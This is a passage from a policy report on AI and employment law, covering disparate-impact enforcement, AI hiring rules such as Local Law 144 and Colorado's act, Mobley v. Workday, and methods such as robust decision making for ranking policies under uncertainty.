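The EEOC is also removing some of the means of proving such claims. In October it sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal could also hurt employers, who would lose an accepted method of showing that a hiring test is justified. On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by type of job, which they had done since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports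 that investigators often used these figures to decide where to look first. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, replied that the agency can still demand data during an investigation. Without the regular reports, however, it will be harder to know which employers to investigate.

### Rules written for AI

Several states, New York City and the European Union have adopted rules aimed at automated decisions.

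| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit of hiring tools, published results, notice to applicants | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Repealed before it took effect; a narrower act starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's employment law | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect at work, notice to workers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
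| California's employment rules | State discrimination law applies to automated tools, four years of records | In force since October 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal for some decisions | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including hiring | Risk management, bias checks, records, human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |

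The best evidence on compliance comes from Local Law 144, and it is discouraging. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tools qualify. Employers that think their tools are exempt publish nothing, so outsiders can't tell them from employers that are ignoring the law.

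Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely looked for violations. A December 2025 audit of enforcement by New York's state comptroller found that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The law also doesn't require a tool to pass the four-fifths test, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue under other laws.

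Colorado's more ambitious 2024 act would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems' effects. The legislature delayed it, and in April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. In May the legislature replaced it with an act that relies on notice, explanation, correction of personal data and human review. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the suit had suspended enforcement, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

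The House and the White House have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by late November 2026 these efforts had not stopped the Colorado and California rules due to take effect in January 2027.

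### Which of these laws are likely to last?

General anti-discrimination law looks more durable than AI-specific rules. Title VII is 62 years old, well past the early years when policies are most vulnerable, and its text has survived an administration that strongly opposes disparate-impact claims. The weakest parts were those that agencies could change on their own. AI-specific rules have a short record, but Colorado's act disappeared within two years, and the EU postponed its requirements before they took effect.

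General laws also draw opposition from fewer organised groups. Colorado's act imposed new paperwork on a fairly small number of companies with good lobbyists. A rule that bans discrimination in general gives the software industry less to campaign against, and the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have spared laws that treat AI the same as other technology. Illinois took this approach by adding its AI provisions to the state's existing Human Rights Act. A legislature could still repeal those provisions separately, but courts and state officials already know how to enforce the rest of the act.

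Courts can still weaken or overturn old laws, though. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the conflict between disparate impact and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection would have to be fought "sooner or later". In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act by only five votes to four, and it has since become more conservative. It could narrow or strike down the doctrine for the whole country. State laws whose text covers discriminatory effects would be safer from a ruling on the meaning of Title VII, but not from a ruling that the Constitution forbids disparate-impact liability.

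General laws can also lose force as circumstances change. In 1991 Congress capped damages for distress and punitive damages in Title VII awards at $300,000 for the largest employers. It has never raised the cap, and inflation has cut its value by more than half.

### Who is liable? *Mobley v. Workday*

Even a law that lasts works only if it can be enforced against someone. Thousands of employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that companies using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. His lawyers argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because the employers had handed part of the screening to its software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on that theory.

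Mobley has won most of the early rulings. In May 2025 Judge Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, because they all challenged the use of the same recommendation system. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar at that stage as low. In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job were outside the state. The judge also allowed a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a sign of disability to proceed.

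None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated. Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make all hiring decisions. In November it asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that customers choose which features to switch on, and that most people in the group have no evidence that any AI feature ever scored them. It adds that the case data doesn't include applicants' ages and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

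These are one side's arguments, and Lin is due to hear them on 9 March 2027. But they show how a vendor and an employer can both avoid liability. The vendor says the employer decided, while the employer may not know how the vendor's model ranks people. If Workday won on this point, applicants could still sue each employer, but few would pay for a separate lawsuit over every job they didn't get.

Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on AI, according to Mills. This makes the employer responsible but leaves the vendor's legal position uncertain.

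### If AI agents made most decisions

Suppose that by 2035 an employer tells an AI agent to fill a vacancy. The agent searches for candidates, contacts and interviews some of them, and makes an offer. One company trained the underlying model, another built the agent, and the employer gave it instructions. Most current laws would still apply to this hire, but parts of them would be much harder to use.

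The four-fifths test requires a list of applicants. If the agent looked through millions of online profiles and contacted 20 people, everyone else was passed over without applying. A court would have to decide whom the agent had considered, and the agent's records might be the only evidence.

Causation could become easier or harder to prove. A plaintiff normally has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, which is difficult if an agent weighs thousands of details differently each time. However, Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. With software, an expert can also change the name on an application and rerun the same decision a thousand times, which would be impossible with a human manager. In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues argued that algorithms could therefore make discrimination easier to detect.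 But this test works only if someone has kept the model, its instructions and the applications. If a company updated its agent every week and deleted the old version, an expert would have little to examine.

A legal standard based on intent would probably fail badly against algorithmic bias. A model that learned a bias from old data has no motive that a court would recognise, and the people who deployed it may not have known about the bias. Under the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, many harmful but accidental biases would be lawful. Employers would also have a reason not to test their systems, because knowing about a bias and keeping the system could look like intent. Disparate impact law, which doesn't require proof of intent, avoids both problems and is therefore the part of existing law best suited to AI. It is also currently under the most political pressure.

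### The right to contest a decision

Europeans have a further protection that doesn't depend on proving discrimination. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

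The norm that a person should be able to challenge a machine's decision is much older than modern AI. France restricted fully automated decisions in 1978, the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995, and the GDPR replaced that rule in 2018. The norm has also spread beyond Europe. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Colorado's new act lets people who receive an adverse decision ask how to correct wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions.

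The word "solely" is a weakness because a company can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. Courts have resisted this tactic. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to remove certain drivers was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

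California's privacy rules define human involvement more strictly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But a business that meets this standard is exempt from the rules altogether, which gives businesses a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. Colorado's act also covers tools that only assist a person, if their output is more than a trivial factor in the decision.

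Even a conscientious reviewer may not correct much of an AI's bias. In a 2025 experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time.

Reviewing every decision would also take a lot of labor. Court filings in the Mobley case refer to about 1.1 billion rejected applications. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 92,000 years of full-time work, or eight years for each of Workday's more than 11,500 customers. Reviewing only the decisions that people contest would take far less time, but many applicants never learn that AI was involved.

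Governments can weaken the norm without abandoning it. An early British proposal, made by a House of Lords committee in 2018, was only for a voluntary code under which companies would tell users about significant AI decisions, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In 2025 Parliament relaxed the rules inherited from the EU, allowing most fully automated decisions as long as people can ask for human intervention. The quality of human review therefore matters more than before.

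### What to improve now

The most useful change would probably be to require employers and vendors to keep each version of a hiring system, its instructions, the applications and the results for at least four years, as California already does for much of this data. Federal rules generally require only one year. Measuring disparities also requires data on applicants' race, sex and age, which an independent body could hold so that neither the hiring manager nor the AI sees it.

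States could write disparate impact into their own discrimination laws where it is missing and adopt their own version of the 1978 guidelines before the federal guidelines disappear. They could also make the developer, vendor and employer jointly liable. An applicant could then sue any of them, and the companies could agree in their contracts who ultimately pays. A developer should have a defence if an employer changed the system in a way the developer had clearly warned against.

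Audits would be more reliable if employers tested the system they use, reported the results by type of job and repeated the test after major updates. New York could close the gap in Local Law 144 by making employers list every hiring tool and explain any exemptions they claim. Regulators could check human review by inserting applications with known mistakes and measuring how many the reviewers correct.

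### Do the rules cost too much?

Business groups object mainly to expense and uncertainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules would cost. The Chamber wants at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. It also considers the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan around.

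The request for a cost estimate is reasonable, especially because Colorado's act also covers small organisations and charities. But some requirements are cheap. The EEOC estimated that the workforce reports it is abolishing cost about $273 million a year, or less than $2 per American worker. Keeping digital records should also become cheaper over time. Human review is the requirement most likely to be costly, and the hardest to automate without defeating its purpose.

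*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that discrimination by AI calls for measures such as standards and research instead of new regulation. Standards would help, but the response to New York City's Local Law 144 suggests that companies disclose little when they can decide for themselves whether a rule applies.

### Do they push firms towards quotas?

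The objection behind the 2025 executive order is more fundamental. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost any practice affects groups differently, so a company can reliably protect itself only by balancing its results by race and sex. The statement also calls the four-fifths test a suspect statistical method.

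This risk is real, since the employer in the earlier example could pass by moving eight women onto the interview list because they are women. But Title VII forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against a city for throwing out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had passed. An employer may therefore fear a lawsuit whether it keeps a test or drops it.

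AI gives employers a better way to reduce disparities without quotas than human judgement does. Emily Black and colleagues point out that developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but produce different disparities. An employer could choose the one with the smallest disparity before it considers any applicant, then apply it to everyone in the same way. Opponents would object that the employer still took race into account when choosing the model, and the courts haven't settled whether that is lawful. Clear legal protection for choosing models this way would reduce the pressure to use quotas.

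### Do they miss the main harms?

A hiring process can be fair and still work badly. For example, a program that chose applicants at random would treat every group equally, on average, but help nobody find suitable work. Bias law also does little to address what happens when many employers buy the same model. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently, only about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten. If they use the same model to fill similar jobs, all ten could reject the same half. The four-fifths test would not detect this if the model treated all groups alike.

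Even perfect enforcement would not create jobs. If unemployment stayed at 10% for a decade, bias law would affect who got the remaining vacancies, which would matter a great deal to the people competing for them. In an economy that needed little human work, decisions about public payments would matter more than decisions about hiring.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fully automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. Many of the wrongly accused had lost benefits or had money taken from their wages and tax refunds. Title VII wouldn't have helped them, because it covers employment and the errors were not mainly about race or sex. They needed prompt notice and an official with the time and authority to correct the mistake. Colorado's new act was adopted mainly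 with employers and lenders in mind, but it also covers public benefits, so it could become more useful as jobs become scarcer and more people rely on those benefits.

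## How can one choose which policies to strengthen first?

Better benefit triggers, faster payments, capital accounts and stronger discrimination law could all help, but no government will do everything at once. Brookings sorts proposals about AI and work into four kinds: brakes that slow automation, steers that influence employers' and workers' choices, buffers that reduce hardship, and shifts that change the role of paid work itself. Governments can use these categories to check that a plan doesn't rely on a single kind of measure, but not to decide where to start.

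### Five estimates

One way to rank policies is to make five estimates for each:

1. Choose a date, such as 2035. Estimate the chance that the improvement will be in force then if a government adopts it now, and the chance if it doesn't.
2. Estimate the chance that it will still work in a temporary shock, in a decade of high unemployment, and in an economy that needs little human work.
3. Estimate how much good it will do if it works.
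4. Estimate how much harm it will do if it stays in force after it has stopped working.
5. Estimate the cost of acting now, including the political effort.

The first three estimates give the added value:

added value = (chance in force if improved now − chance if not) × chance it still works × benefit

The difference between the two chances is called policy persistence, and here it applies to the improvement rather than the whole programme. Unemployment insurance will almost certainly exist in 2035, but it may never get a better trigger unless somebody works for one.

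The last two estimates are amounts to subtract. To get the expected harm, one multiplies the same difference in chances by the chance that the policy no longer works and by the harm it would then do.

As an example, compare automatic benefit extensions with a faster payment system, assuming that AI is displacing many workers in 2035. All the numbers are invented. There is a 50% chance that the shock is temporary, a 30% chance of lasting high unemployment and a 20% chance that the economy needs little human work. The extensions have an 80%, 60% and 10% chance of working in these scenarios, so their overall chance is

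0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 60%

| | Automatic extensions | Faster payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in force in 2035 if adopted now | 50% | 90% |
| Chance in force in 2035 if not | 30% | 60% |
| Chance it still works | 60% | 80% |
| Benefit if it works | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| **Added value** | **$18 billion** | **$12 billion** |
| Harm if it no longer works | $25 billion | None |
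| Expected harm | $2 billion | None |
| Cost of acting | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| **Net value** | **$15 billion** | **$9 billion** |

The extensions rank first if there is a 30% chance that Congress would create them anyway, but at 40% their net value falls to $7 billion and the payment system ranks first. Nobody can estimate what Congress will do by 2035 accurately enough to distinguish a 30% chance from a 40% chance.

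The example uses one benefit figure for all three scenarios, whereas a fuller calculation would estimate the benefit in each scenario and then average them. It also assumes that the government will act. If Congress had only a one-in-ten chance of passing the extensions, a campaign for them would be worth $1.6 billion before its costs. A campaigner might do better to work on a payment system that a state can build without Congress.

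Scoring policies separately can also mislead, because some depend on each other. An automatic extension is worth much less if the state can't pay it on time, as happened in 2020. A government that can afford only one of two such policies should compare their separate values, but one that can afford both should estimate their combined value.

### Robust decision making

Better forecasts would make the ranking more reliable, but they may not arrive in time. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Robert Lempert warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems like climate change. He helped develop an alternative, robust decision making, at RAND, an American research organisation.

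The method grew out of arguments at RAND about computer simulations of war. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming conflict while the British fleet was still at sea. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. RAND eventually responded by running such models thousands of times with different assumptions and looking for plans that rarely fail badly.

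Analysts often measure failure as regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan in the same future:

regret = result of the best plan in that future − result of this plan

The following results are again invented, in billions of dollars of benefit.

| Plan | Temporary shock | Decade of high unemployment | Little human work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | 100 | 60 | 10 | 190 |
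| Universal cash payments | 30 | 50 | 200 | 70 |
| Some of each | 70 | 70 | 150 | 50 |

A planner who was 90% sure the shock would be temporary would choose longer unemployment benefits, which have the highest expected result. If the economy instead came to need little human work, that choice would be $190 billion worse than the best plan. Doing some of each is never more than $50 billion worse than the best plan, so it is the most robust of the three by this measure.

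In a full analysis, a computer searches the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. The analysts then revise the plan, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and test it again. RAND applied the method to automation policy in *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), using thousands of possible futures to look for ways to maintain growth while limiting inequality.

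### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people, provided a larger and more practical test of this approach. The rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were due to expire in 2026. Scientists expect the river to become drier, but they disagree about how much and how fast. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, didn't want to rely on a single estimate of risk. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that such an estimate would depend heavily on which future river flows the analysts assumed, and there was no agreement on the right assumption.

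The agency combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs to create 1,200 futures, each running from 2027 to 2060. It ranked the plans by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Then it used an algorithm to find the conditions that best separated success from failure.

One plan was likely to miss the Lake Powell goal if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. The lowest ten-year average on record, from 2012 to 2021, was 11.8 million, so the plan would probably fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past. Officials could use that finding without agreeing on how likely a drought was.

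The analysis didn't settle who should give up water. The seven states that share the river had not agreed on long-term rules after four years of talks, so the federal government proposed its own plan in July 2026. The headline of Cohen and Fernandez (2026) gives two states' reactions: *Utah is 'encouraged' while Arizona sees the feds' Colorado River plan as 'draconian'*. A plan that does well in most futures can still put much of the burden on one group.

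The method also has technical weaknesses. Ranking plans by the share of futures in which they succeed gives every future the same weight, so an analyst who includes more droughts will make cautious plans look better. If plans are ranked by their largest regret, one very unlikely future can determine the result. Measures of robustness sometimes rank plans differently, and none can account for a future that nobody included.

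Robust decision making also needs a model, which can be expensive to build, and running a poor model 10,000 times would not correct its flaws. Engineers know a good deal about how water moves through a system of dams, but economists know much less about how AI would affect employment, and nobody has a reliable model of how Congress behaves.

A simpler version is still useful for choosing between policies. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, suggests using cost–benefit analysis to find which disagreements change the policies' ranking. In the worked example, the automatic extensions rank above the payment system only if the chance that Congress would create the extensions anyway is below 37.5%. People who disagree about many other things could focus on estimating that chance, or choose a policy that doesn't depend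 on it.

### Comparing six candidates

Like *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) favours measures that would help in many scenarios. It adds that if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some heads of AI companies predict, many preparations may not be ready in time. The date a policy starts to help therefore matters as much as how long it lasts.

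The table applies the five estimates to six candidates. Every entry is a judgement, including the order.

| Candidate | What acting now adds | Where it would work | Harm if it persists wrongly | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and identity systems | A lot, because they take years to build and test | All three scenarios | Low, if the law protects people's data | Moderate | 1 |
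| Independent labour statistics | A lot, because nobody can collect missing data later | All three scenarios, with changes to what they measure | Very low | Low | 2 |
| Automatic benefit extensions | Something, though Congress often extends benefits anyway | Temporary shock, and partly in a decade of high unemployment | Low to moderate | Low until a crisis | 3 |
| General anti-discrimination law | Something, mainly by protecting disparate-impact claims in state law | Wherever people compete for jobs, loans or housing | Moderate, if firms respond with quotas | Low | 4 |
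| Universal capital accounts | A lot, because investments need decades to grow | An economy that needs little human work, if it arrives late enough | Moderate, because money is locked away | High | 5 |
| AI-specific bias audits | Little, because such laws are new and easy to weaken | As long as employers use the kinds of tools the rules describe | Moderate, if a pass gives false reassurance | Low | 6 |

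Payment systems and statistics come first because they would be useful in all three scenarios and because automatic triggers and universal payments depend on them. Brookings points out that existing trackers of AI-related job losses rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations that AI could affect, so the statistics could be much improved.

The middle of the ranking is much less certain. Automatic extensions could rank first if Congress seemed likely to do nothing in the next crisis. General anti-discrimination law could rank above them if the Supreme Court seemed ready to narrow disparate impact under Title VII, since states would then have only a short time to strengthen their own laws.

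How high capital accounts should rank depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money invested in 2027 would grow by about a fifth by 2031, but more than fourfold by 2057. If transformative AI is 30 years away and the accounts survive that long, they could belong near the top. A government that is unsure of the timing could set up the accounts with small deposits and decide later whether to add more.

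Bias audits rank last because of how the current laws work, not because testing is useless. Brookings views rules on employers' algorithms more favourably, as an existing basis for regulating AI at work. An audit requirement written into a general discrimination law, with a penalty for failing to test, would score better than a separate law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

### Keeping the ability to correct mistakes

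Any of these judgements could be wrong, so it matters how easily a later government could change the policy. Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019), in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, write that early in a technology's development, governments don't know enough about its effects to control it well. By the time they do, companies and other interests have grown up around it and resist control. A government that acts early therefore needs a way to revise its policy. Hilton, in *AI & Policy 1/3*, is very wary of using untested methods for this.

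A review clause requires someone to examine a policy after a set time. It is the safest of the common methods because the policy continues by default, but Congress can ignore the findings. A stronger clause would name the data reviewers must use and require Congress to vote on their recommendations. It could also bring the review forward if conditions changed quickly, for example if unemployment stayed above 8% for a year. However, a compulsory vote gives opponents a regular chance to attack the policy, so it suits programmes that already have strong support.

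### When an expiry date helps

An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a policy, because it ends if they do nothing. The worked example shows why this could be a bad bargain for automatic benefit extensions. If there is a 20% chance that Congress would fail to renew them while they still worked, the expected loss is

0.6 × 0.2 × $150 billion = $18 billion

The most that an expiry date could save, by always removing the extensions once they had stopped working, is

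0.4 × $25 billion = $10 billion

The answer could be different for a new rule on bias audits. Suppose the rule has a 50% chance of still working, and would bring $5 billion in benefits if it works and do $5 billion in harm if it doesn't. With the same risk of non-renewal, an expiry date would cost $0.5 billion in expected benefits and could prevent up to $2.5 billion in expected harm.

Repeated expiry dates are especially dangerous. If a programme needs renewal every five years and has an 80% chance each time, its chance of surviving four renewals is only 41%. Such expiry dates would ruin capital accounts and are also a serious risk for benefits whose recipients have little political influence, as the 2021 child tax credit showed.

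It also matters whether anyone has to act when a temporary policy expires. The Colorado River rules adopted in 2007 were temporary so that officials could learn from using them. They proved too weak, and their expiry forced a replacement. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), letting them lapse would have limited cuts to water users in Arizona, California and Nevada to 600,000 acre-feet a year. The replacement allows cuts of up to 3 million. The Secretary of the Interior had to act even though the states disagreed, because a 1968 law requires the Secretary to manage the reservoirs. Nobody had a similar duty to replace the payments that families lost when the expanded child tax credit ended.

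Expiry dates work best for experimental rules and emergency powers, where letting the policy lapse would do little damage or an official must replace it. If a benefit must have an expiry date, the law could postpone that date while unemployment is high, so that payments don't stop during a crisis.

### Delegated powers

Delegated powers let an agency adjust a policy without a new law. For example, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework in August, when the river's two main reservoirs had recently reached record lows. The framework sets broad limits, such as releasing between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, and officials will normally write new operating rules within those limits every two years.

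Congress could do something similar with unemployment insurance by letting the Labor Department choose how many extra weeks of benefits to pay, between 13 and 52, when unemployment is high. It could also let the department switch to another statistic if the household survey failed. The department could make these changes much faster than Congress could pass a new law, which would reduce the risk of policy drift.

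But a hostile administration can use the same power to weaken a policy, as the EEOC is doing by withdrawing its guidelines on disparate impact. Courts may also object, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Congress would therefore have to state clearly what the department may change. Congress could also protect claimants by writing the 13-week minimum into the law. An administration that disliked the programme could then cut the extra weeks to 13, but would need Congress to abolish them.
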